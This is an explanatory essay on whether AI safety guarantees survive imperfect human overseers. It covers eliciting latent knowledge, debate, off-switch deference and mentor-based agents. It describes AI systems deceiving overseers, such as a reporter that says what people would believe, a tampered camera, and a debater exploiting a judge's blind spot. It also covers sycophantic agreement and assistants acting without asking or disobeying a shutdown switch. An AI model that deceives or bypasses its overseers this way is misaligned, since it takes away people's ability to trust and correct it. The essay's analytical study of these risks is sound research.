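A formal guarantee, such as Carey and Everitt's theorem, applies to any person who satisfies its conditions. It remains true even if GPT-4o overrates gamblers or people trust a wrong answer. Experiments can only test whether particular people satisfy the conditions, and most of the experiments above didn't measure the relevant quantity. A correlation across thousands of ordinary choices is weak evidence about the rare mistakes that do the most harm.

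Small prediction errors can also matter more than a correlation suggests. In the savings example with a fixed baseline of 50, the powerful tool passed if the user noticed the hazard at least 95.5 percent of the time. An AI that predicted 96 percent would approve the tool. If the true figure were 94 percent, only two percentage points lower, the user's expected payoff would be 34 instead of the predicted 56, and the tool should have failed.

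Studies of human reviewers have a similar limit. No number of successes can show that a reviewer is vigilant with probability 1, although a single missed shutdown can show that they aren't. If a reviewer makes the right decision 1,000 times in a row, and the cases are independent and alike, the data still can't rule out a failure rate of about 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. If each failure causes a loss of 10,000, that rate means an average loss of 30 per decision.

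## Can people be informed well enough to make the assumption true?

Collman accepted that an AI can harmlessly assume people know what it knows if they actually know it. The AI could try to make this true by telling them, but the assumption would also have to be true when the AI is off, which Collman called a high bar.

An AI can inform people only while it is on. In the savings example, someone with all of the AI's knowledge would earn 80 without any tool, while a real person would earn 50. Good warnings can raise what the real person earns with the powerful tool, but they can't help someone who never switches it on.

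A user who has learned how fees work still knows it after switching the tool off, but a warning about today's dangerous position is useless next month. Lasting lessons like the first make Turner's test harder to pass, because he wanted the inequality to hold at every later moment. Once a tool has taught its user to earn 70 alone, it has to deliver at least 70 from then on. A developer who selects tools by this test therefore has some reason to prefer tools that teach little.

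What people know while the AI is on matters more for safety, because Collman's knife-edge comes from overrating the people using it. This part of the assumption could hold if the AI shared its information and people could tell that it had.

### Judging work by someone who knows more

Christiano studied a version of this difficulty under the name *informed oversight*. An overseer rewards an agent for good work, but the agent knows things about the work that the overseer doesn't. In one of his examples, the agent has to produce original art. If an original painting deserves 6 points, and a copy of an obscure masterpiece deserves 0 but looks like a 9, an overseer who sees only the canvas will give the copy a higher reward.

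Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that this can happen even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. If the agent can't predict how the overseer's reward for a piece of work will differ from the work's true value, it does best by making the work as valuable as it can. The copying agent can predict the difference because it knows where the picture came from.

Information about how the agent worked can help the overseer evaluate what it produced. If the agent looks up other paintings while making its own, the overseer can check which ones. But if it memorized them during training, there may be no record that a person can read. Christiano also considered an agent that defends a computer network. The overseer might see all the same data as the agent but not understand what the agent has inferred from it.

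### The diamond and the camera

The overseer could also ask the AI. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why the answers might not be honest. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still looks fine.

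To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that someone would tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues proposed adding a *reporter*, a part of the system that uses the same internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that it stays honest in harder ones.

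Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The *direct translator* puts what the AI has worked out into human terms, while the *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. The table compares them.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
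| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond and fakes the video | Diamond | No | Yes |

Only cases like the first two rows can be used as training data, because people would label cases like the third wrongly. If a few of those are included anyway, training favors the wrong reporter. For example, if faked videos fool the labelers in 1 case out of 100, the human simulator matches all 100 labels and the direct translator matches only 99.

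More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on them. A sufficiently capable system might defeat any set of sensors. They also thought it dangerous to depend on adding sensors faster than a powerful AI can find plans that fool them.

### Perfect feedback is not enough

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) formalizes this argument as theorems. It calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives what the AI considers most probable. For a capable enough AI with enough information, truthful and honest answers are the same, so rewarding correct answers also rewards honesty wherever people can check.

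According to one theorem, if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that an AI can learn, every AI that does as well as possible on the training objective in all circumstances will give the answers the evaluator believes. Random mistakes don't have this effect because there is no pattern to learn.

The other theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In Friedl and colleagues' example, an engineer correctly labels pieces of code as sound or faulty, and an AI learns to predict the labels. Later it examines code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. An AI that reports whether the code is sound and an AI that reports what the engineer would say fit the training data equally well, so a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable AI systems may produce either one.

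The second theorem shows only that training may go wrong, not how likely that is. It covers only methods that evaluate an AI by its behavior. A method that looked inside the AI, or that for some other reason favored honest systems, might succeed, but Friedl and colleagues don't offer one.

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano considered keeping the AI ignorant about people so that it couldn't predict what they would believe, but he concluded that this probably wouldn't work. The AI can learn a lot about how people think from human artifacts and from the training itself, since it has to learn to answer people's questions. He was also uneasy about a safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system.

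Another idea was to detect human simulators by their internal calculations. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe proposals to train a reporter whose calculations are useless for predicting what a person will believe. But an honest reporter also has to translate into human concepts, so it needs some of the same information.

### Elicitation in 2026

Nobody has a reliable way to inform people that well yet. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested two families of techniques on language models from 2024. One family trains on easy questions with known answers, in the hope that the results carry over to hard ones. The other uses no known answers and looks for judgments that are consistent with each other, either in what a model says or in its internal activity.

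Both had done well on standard tests, so Canavan and colleagues made the tests more like real use. In one test, a model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen one of them. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. This is probably because the methods find whatever distinction stands out most in the model, and someone's opinion stands out more than punctuation. If what a person believes stands out more than what is true, the methods would report the person's beliefs instead of the truth, as the human simulator does.

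In another test, the methods had to distinguish malicious computer commands from harmless ones. When at least 99 percent of the training examples were harmless, only one method scored above 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. That method had learned from easy questions, and it scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people need these methods most where they can't check the answers.

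*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) uses the informed-human assumption in an unexpected way. During training, the researchers told a model how gullible its evaluator was. The model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right, and its reward for agreeing with a wrong answer increased with the stated gullibility. After training, they told the model that the evaluator couldn't be fooled at all, a level that hadn't been used in training. It then agreed with 21.6 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without the descriptions.

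In the earlier case, an AI that assumed people knew everything had no incentive to tell them anything. Here someone has asked a direct question, and the same assumption removes the incentive to flatter them, because the model expects them to catch every error. But three of the nine training runs failed, and any adult could have checked the task.

The evidence is more encouraging for models that have no particular incentive to misreport. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used many responses from each model to infer what it believed about a case, then checked how much of this a single question would reveal. For the best models, one stated probability gave more than 90 percent of the predictive power of the full inference. Weaker models did worse. So a strong model's stated estimate usually fits its other behavior, which is reassuring for ordinary advice. The paper didn't test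 models that were rewarded in training for telling people what they already believe.

Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by explaining how a network produces its behavior. In *returning to arc*, the incoming executive director of the Alignment Research Center writes that its agenda is to find such mechanistic explanations and use them to detect misalignment. Handing this work to AI systems is risky because people still have to judge the results. In a 2026 piece on automated alignment research, Anthropic lists eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks that are hard to supervise, and cites an argument that flawed human judgment on such tasks can let an automated researcher's errors through.

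Even a perfect method would draw out only what the AI knows. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test with an invented person who likes any poem that mentions the sun. A model was asked which of two poems was better without being told about this taste, and the paper's method did no better than chance. Similarly, an AI that tells the town planners everything it knows about motorways can't tell them whether they value quiet.

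### Two advocates and a judge

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to inform a weak judge by making two AI systems compete. They argue for opposite answers and the judge rewards the winner, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The debaters may have read a long document that the judge hasn't. If one quotes a page as evidence that a bridge passed inspection, the other can quote a later page showing that the approval was withdrawn.

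In theory, a judge in a debate may only need to check one small point. Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of a ledger with 1,024 entries. Each states a subtotal for each half. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, so they split that half in the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single entry. The judge only has to check ten simple additions and look up that entry.

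Nayebi, who proved the corrigibility results described above, also examines debate in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), a paper on the cost of agreement. He writes that debate relies critically on "exact verification by a correct and unbiased human judge". He compares versions of debate from 2018 to 2025 and finds that they work for AI systems with limited computing power, but don't account for a human judgment costing more than an AI's.

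Occasional random slips by the judge are tolerable, since a second debate before another judge will usually correct them. A consistent error is much worse. Suppose the judge always misreads one smudged entry in the ledger. A random audit of one entry would hit it less than 0.1 percent of the time, but a dishonest debater that knew about the smudge would put its false figure there and win every time. Training a debater to win also trains it to find such weaknesses. Other judges would help only if they didn't misread the same entry, and people often fail on the same items.

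Many arguments don't divide into parts as neatly as a ledger does. A dishonest debater might offer a chain of 1,000 plausible steps with one flaw that neither side can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, but any step it challenges will almost certainly be sound. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, listed by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and dated June 2025, addresses this problem. A protocol that solved it would stop a debater from hiding a flaw in a long argument, but the judge would still have to recognize the flaw when someone pointed to it.

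### When messages help, and when they reduce deference

In the off-switch game, honest communication can make the informed-human assumption exactly true. In the File Deletion example, the assistant knows the type of code and the user knows the version of the operating system. An assistant that wrongly assumes the user also knows the type of code expects a payoff of 2 but gets 1. If it can send the user one truthful word, "legacy" or "modern", the user approves exactly the two combinations that work, and the payoff is 2.

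Garber and colleagues prove this in general. If the AI has at least as many possible messages as possible observations, it can pass on everything it sees, and some best plan has it always wait for the person. Conversely, if the person can tell the AI everything they see, some best plan has the AI never wait. Full communication therefore allows whichever of them receives the information to decide alone.

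The effect on deference is harder to predict with fewer messages. More messages never lower the best achievable payoff, but Garber and colleagues show that giving an AI more messages can make it defer to the person less. Limiting what the person can say can also have this effect.

A variant of File Deletion with invented payoffs shows how extra messages can have this effect. The user sees which of three versions they have, the assistant sees which of three types of code it has, and all nine combinations are equally likely.

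| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2 | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| Version 3 | −5 | −5 | −1 |

The next table gives the best plan for each number of messages.

| What the assistant can send | Best plan for the assistant | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always wait | 12/9 |
| One of two messages | Announce type A or B and wait, but run type C without asking | 15/9 |
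| One of three messages | Announce the type and always wait | 16/9 |

Without messages, the user approves on versions 1 and 2 and refuses on version 3, which suits type C perfectly and the other types fairly well. Two messages are best used to identify types A and B, so that the user can approve each only on the version where it works, but this leaves no message for type C. If the assistant announced type C as type A, the user would approve only on version 1, for a total of 3 across the three versions. Running it without asking gives a higher total, 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. With a third message, the assistant could identify type C too, and would no longer do better by not asking.

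A designer who improved an assistant's ability to explain itself might therefore see it ask permission less often, then more often after a further improvement. If the designer required the assistant always to wait, it could achieve at most 14/9 with two messages. That is only 1/9 less than the best plan achieves, and the user keeps control in every case.

### The price of agreement

Real AI systems know far more than a few messages can carry. Nayebi asks how much people and AI systems would have to communicate to reach similar estimates of how good things are. In his model, N parties discuss M objectives. For each objective, every pair of parties must end up with expected values that differ by at most ε, with high probability. He proves that in the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of

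M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits of communication, even if everyone is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power.

For one person and one AI, N is 2. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, while halving ε adds only a fixed amount for each objective. Greater precision therefore adds little to the bound compared with covering more of what people care about.

The number of possible situations, D, can matter much more. Nayebi considers a class of methods in which each bit changes the parties' beliefs only gradually and they first settle on shared starting beliefs. The lower bound then becomes

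M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε))

where ν measures how far apart their beliefs were at the start. With ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and logarithms to base 2, the term in parentheses is about 107 for a thousand situations and about 100,007 for a million.

Limited computing power makes it harder to inform people. Even for two parties with one objective, shared starting beliefs and very loose standards, Nayebi's upper limit on how long his procedure takes exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. The limit applies to one procedure that closely imitates ideal reasoners, so it doesn't prove that every conversation must take that long. But he also shows that rare events can force procedures of this type to use many samples. If two parties' beliefs differ by only ν, the procedure may need about 1/ν samples before the conversation starts, or about a million for a difference of one in a million.

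These lower bounds all describe the hardest cases, and many everyday questions are easier. Agreement also requires less than Collman's assumption does. Two people can agree on the chance of rain even if one has studied the radar and the other has only heard the forecast. Nayebi recommends that designers choose a small set of objectives and focus on the situations most critical for safety. For the savings tool, that would mean telling users about the dangerous positions and leaving out most of its information about the market.

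### Having information, understanding it and acting on it

A person can receive all of an AI's data and still understand less than the AI does. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera and LiDAR feeds to its operator. LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. The operator has the same data as the AI but can't read the point cloud, so the AI has a much better idea of the size and shape of nearby objects. Giving the operator a log of everything the drone observed would satisfy a rule about sharing information, but it wouldn't help the operator steer.

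People who understand a message may still not act on it. In File Deletion, suppose the assistant always announces the type of code and waits, but the user takes the announcement into account only with probability q. Otherwise they decide from the version number alone, as they would have without the message. The expected payoff is

2q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + q

Running legacy code without asking earns the assistant 7/4. Informing the user therefore earns more only if they use the information more than 75 percent of the time. With an inattentive user, an assistant that maximizes the payoff again has a reason not to ask.

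Losses at each stage also compound. The powerful savings tool was worth using only if the user caught the hazard at least 95.5 percent of the time. Suppose the tool's warning reaches the user 98 percent of the time, the user understands 98 percent of the warnings that arrive, and the user cancels the position after 98 percent of the warnings understood. The user then catches the hazard only 94.1 percent of the time and would do better with no tool.

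## Can a guarantee cover people who know less and make mistakes?

An AI that can't teach people everything it knows might still be safe for them if its guarantee allows for their mistakes. Turner left open the question of whether anyone can prove probable non-obstruction from conservative assumptions about people. A few lines of algebra partly answer it.

### How steeply the payoff depends on skill

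Suppose a designer assumes a person of a certain ability, and the real person falls short of it by an amount d. The argument needs three premises, which have to hold for every goal in S:

- The AI passes Turner's test for the assumed person.
- With the AI off, the assumed person does at least as well as the real one.
- With the AI on, each unit of shortfall lowers the payoff by at most L.

It follows that

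V(real, on) ≥ V(assumed, on) − L × d ≥ V(assumed, off) − L × d ≥ V(real, off) − L × d

so switching the AI on costs the real person at most L × d.

For the powerful savings tool, L is 1,100, because a user who notices the hazard with probability q gets 1,100q − 1,000. If the designer assumes that q is 1 and it is really 0.9, the bound is 110. The user's actual loss is 60, taking 50 as the payoff without the tool. The bound is 50 too high because it ignores what the assumed person gains from the tool, which is also 50. Taking this gain into account, an AI obstructs nobody whose shortfall is at most

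(assumed person's gain) / L

For the savings tool, that is 50/1,100, or about 4.5 percentage points, which gives the same 95.5 percent threshold as before.

This answers Turner's question conditionally. If a designer can show with 99 percent confidence that a user's shortfall is below the limit, the designer can be at least 99 percent confident that the AI is non-obstructive for that user. The reasoning is conservative about both the shortfall and the limit.

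The premises can fail, though. No finite L exists for Collman's knife-edge AI, because a small mistake can do unlimited harm. The second premise fails if knowledge makes people do worse on their own, as when a well-informed investor trades too often. People also fall short in several ways that can't be measured on one scale. A designer could instead let d be the probability that the real person acts differently from the assumed one. L is then at most the gap between the best and worst outcomes, but d grows as the AI is used more.

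Warnings and training can reduce d, while loss limits, waiting periods and undo buttons reduce L. Suppose the savings tool closed every dangerous position once it had lost 100, and this lowered the best payoff from 100 to 90. L would fall to 190. The user who notices 90 percent of hazards would get 71 instead of −10, and someone who never misses one would get 90 instead of 100. If nobody knows exactly how skilled the users are, an AI should avoid plans whose payoff depends steeply on their skill.

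An AI could also achieve this by making people irrelevant. The donut-picking AI in Turner's game has an L of zero, since the person's skill no longer affects anything. The first premise excludes it, because the dog lover does worse when it is on. A good plan's payoff should therefore depend on what people want but not much on how well they pursue it. This is hard to arrange when an AI can learn what people want only from what they do, because clumsy actions reveal less.

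### Comparing the AI with a real human

The bound requires an estimate of how far people fall short. Other proofs avoid needing one by comparing the AI with a particular human, usually called a mentor or advisor, who takes over when the AI asks. The baseline then includes whatever mistakes that human makes.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) explain why an AI might need a mentor. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and an agent with no prior knowledge can't tell which is which. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that agents can recover from any error.

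*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that handles such dangers by assuming the worst. The agent ranks many models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a set share of its belief, such as 95 percent. It then picks the plan with the best worst case under those models. It defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan has a worst case of zero.

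Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while its probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of almost any kind, even if its designers never thought of that event. For any event that hasn't happened yet, there is a gloomy model that matches the real world until the event and then predicts zero reward forever. Experience can't refute this model before the event happens, so a pessimistic enough agent keeps taking it into account. The probability that the agent causes the event first is at most

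(1 − s) / w

where s is the share of belief covered and w is the probability the agent gave the gloomy model at the start. If w is one in a thousand, s must be 99.999 percent to keep the risk down to 1 percent.

This protects people only if the mentor doesn't cause the catastrophe either, but the mentor doesn't have to recognize dangers. Cohen and Hutter note that people may fail to see that a series of actions leads to disaster and still be very unlikely to take those actions themselves. The requirement that the mentor not cause a catastrophe is easier to satisfy than Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition.

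If the mentor performs poorly, the agent only has to match that low reward. And once the mentor has caused a disaster, it is no longer unprecedented, so the theorem doesn't rule out the agent repeating it. However, the agent can outperform its mentor. In one example, the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

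The calculations are intractable except with very simple sets of models. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design, although its agent isn't computable either. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes a huge negative reward is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore believes it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying something new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected reward falls too low, and at random times so it can learn.

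This agent learns to do about as well as the best of several mentors at almost every step. If the imagined loss is large enough, the agent also never causes an event with a short description before a mentor does. Each extra bit in the description doubles the loss required, so a disaster that takes ten more bits to describe needs a loss about a thousand times larger. Adding a mentor can raise the standard of performance, but it also adds someone who might cause the disaster first. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent would avoid even a harmless achievement if it was beyond all its mentors, because it can't tell good novelties from bad ones.

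### Unskilled but never reckless

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent can approach the best possible reward, even if its advisor earns less, as long as the advisor never enters a trap (a state that permanently reduces what the agent can achieve) and has at least a small chance of taking the best action in every situation. An advisor who makes the best choice one time in a hundred and otherwise wastes time harmlessly would qualify.

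The agent becomes nearly optimal as it plans further ahead. If its planning horizon grows 16-fold, the bound on its average shortfall halves, while the number of times it asks for help only about doubles. The proof covers finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses.

The advisor needs very little skill but must never take an action that leads into a trap, so the proof doesn't cover someone who makes fatal mistakes even rarely. The algorithm treats an action as safe if, under every hypothesis it still considers, the advisor has some chance of taking that action. If a real advisor presses a disastrous button one time in a thousand, the agent may conclude that the button is safe and press it whenever doing so looks useful.

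### Asking in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures an agent by its chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe. The paper first shows that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own right answer. The agent never asks about most sections, so it has to guess, and the small risks from wrong guesses add up.

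Their positive result assumes that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent uses the mentor's action from one situation in another, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The constant plays the same role as L in the bound above, with unfamiliarity in place of missing skill. The mentor's policy must also belong to a class that an ordinary algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent follows such an algorithm but asks the mentor for help whenever a situation is too far from those it has already asked about. The gap between the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's shrinks to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help.

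A poor mentor makes this guarantee nearly worthless. If the mentor has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is about 37 percent, and an agent with the same chance of surviving satisfies the theorem. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

The later paper extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world they can damage permanently. Its guarantee is again relative to the mentor, who may be far from optimal. The bound on requests for help grows roughly as

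T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps would require about 100,000 requests with two features and more than 500,000 with ten. The agent also needs a perfect way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is. Plaut and colleagues call this a major open problem, and say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

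In all these designs, the AI tends to ask for help when something is new, and the mentor may find it new too. A driver who supervises a car on a thousand ordinary trips gets little practice for the moment when the software hands back control. The AI may also have created the difficulty, so a mentor's safe record when in control doesn't show that the mentor can handle it. Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers must study whether mentors can avoid bad events even when they inherit the results of other policies' actions.

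### Staying close to what the user would do

Kosoy later proposed that, judged by the users' own beliefs, an AI shouldn't make things worse than if the users had acted without it. This condition resembles non-obstruction, but it averages over what users think might be true, so it allows hedging.

*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* explains an algorithm meant to satisfy this principle. The user and the AI can take the same actions, for example by typing on one keyboard. The user regularly reports how likely they are to succeed or fail if they continue without the AI, and how soon. At first, the AI mostly lets the user work, to learn what they tend to do and which actions later make them more optimistic.

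The AI samples a few actions that the user might have taken and picks the most promising. If it could choose any action that would make the user most optimistic, it might find a way to make them overconfident. With five samples, an action that the user would take 1 percent of the time has at most about a 5 percent chance of being chosen. The AI can therefore improve on the user's typical choices without making their rare mistakes much more common.

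Repetition weakens this protection. Over 20 steps, the user would take the harmful action at least once with probability 18 percent, while an AI that picked it whenever it appeared among its samples would do so with probability 63 percent. A commenter on the explainer worried that repeated sampling could produce an unaligned AI that achieves its own goals through actions that look human, but added that Kosoy's version avoids this by relying on the user's estimates of success.

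Those estimates then have to be accurate. In the same discussion, Kosoy described how the assumptions about people had weakened. One early scheme required users to take the best action more often than any other, the 2019 algorithm requires them only to take it sometimes and avoid traps, and the newer proposal requires even less. But the commenter pointed out that the newer proposal still requires well-calibrated probabilities of success. Participants in Sun and colleagues' experiment became more overconfident after seeing an AI's answer, so users' reports may become less reliable once the AI starts helping.

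### Preserving people's power

Heitzig and Potham's robot aims to preserve people's power and has no mentor to match. Turner thought that empowering people and then letting them take over would usually be good, even if they planned badly, unless they were more anti-rational than rational. Collman describes an exception, a person whose software drops a minus sign.

The model behind Heitzig and Potham's menu formula shows how they allow for mistakes. If a robot offers k options, a Boltzmann-rational person gets the one they want with probability

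p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

and the robot scores the menu as k × p^ζ. When ζ is 2, a certain success counts as 1 but an even chance counts as only 1/4, so the robot stops adding options when they make people too unreliable.

At the best menu size, p is close to 1 − 1/ζ for anyone who is reasonably reliable. If ζ is 2, the robot therefore keeps adding options until these people get what they want only about half the time, however able they are. For them to succeed 90 percent of the time, the designer would have to set ζ to about 10, and the robot would then offer someone with β = 3 about two options instead of 19. Most of the protection against mistakes therefore comes from the designer's choice of ζ.

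The same exponent can also create spikes. Suppose a person may have either of two goals. One plan gives them a 50 percent chance of reaching whichever goal they have. Another gives them an 80 percent chance of reaching the first goal and no chance of reaching the second. With ζ at 2, the first plan scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the second scores 0.64. A robot that compared plans only by this score would give up the second goal, even if that was the one the person had. Collman's worry about maximizing a total across goals applies here, and rewarding reliability makes the problem worse.

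### Not knowing how able someone is

A robot that limits people's options according to their rationality has to estimate that rationality, and may be unsure. Suppose it thinks β is equally likely to be 3 or 5. It could plan for the less reliable person, plan for the more reliable one, or choose the menu with the highest average chance of success across the two. The table compares these approaches with ζ = 2.

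| The robot plans for | Options offered | Success if β = 3 | Success if β = 5 | Score if β = 3 | Score if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The less reliable person | 19 | 53% | 89% | 5.3 | 15.1 |
| The average | 100 | 17% | 60% | 2.8 | 36.0 |
| The more reliable person | 147 | 12% | 50% | 2.2 | 37.4 |

Averaging mostly benefits the more reliable person, who can make much better use of a long menu. The less reliable person gets only about half the score they could have had. Planning for the worst case protects the less reliable person, but the more reliable one loses about 60 percent of their score and isn't offered options they could have handled. If the robot also considered someone with β = 1, the worst-case menu would shrink to about two options for everyone.

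By this measure, overrating someone is no worse than underrating them, since either error loses about 60 percent of the best score. But a mistake here only gives people an option they didn't want, whereas in the savings example a missed hazard costs 1,000 and using the simple tool unnecessarily costs a careful person 40. The case for assuming less ability is strongest where mistakes are disastrous and much weaker where people can choose again.

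A compromise would be to apply Cohen and Hutter's method to models of the human. The AI would keep the most probable models until they covered a set share of its belief, then plan for the worst of those. If it thought a user was 80 percent likely to be careful and 20 percent likely to be careless, it would ignore carelessness with the share set at 75 percent, but plan as if the user were certain to be careless with it set at 95 percent. Someone has to choose that share, and a small change in it can switch everyone from one tool to the other.

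An AI could also start by trusting people and become more cautious when they do something unexpected. Suppose a user of the savings tool suddenly sells everything at a loss. The AI starts with three explanations, shown here with invented probabilities.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of such a sale | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, with ordinary goals | 85% | 1% | 16% |
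| Confused | 10% | 20% | 37% |
| Capable, with an urgent need for cash | 5% | 50% | 47% |

If the AI left out the third explanation, it would be about 70 percent sure that the user was confused. It might then delay the sale or hide the button, which would hurt someone who had a bill to pay that day. This is the same error as mistaking a deliberately tipped coffee cup for an accident, but here the AI also takes away the person's choice. People with unusual goals would suffer most, because their behavior surprises the AI most often.

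A person pressing the off switch can also surprise the AI. If the AI trusts people less after a surprise, it may have more reason to ignore the switch, since Milli and colleagues showed that disobeying an imperfect person can lead to better outcomes than obeying. A safer rule would have the AI respond to surprise by limiting its own actions rather than people's. But if it does this by handing over control, as the Golden Handcuffs agent does, the person who takes over may actually be confused.

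A pause can help if neither the AI nor the person is reliable enough to continue. A car can pull over, and a savings tool can stop opening new positions. But a surgical robot halfway through an operation may have no safe way to stop, so its designers have to rely on somebody's skill.
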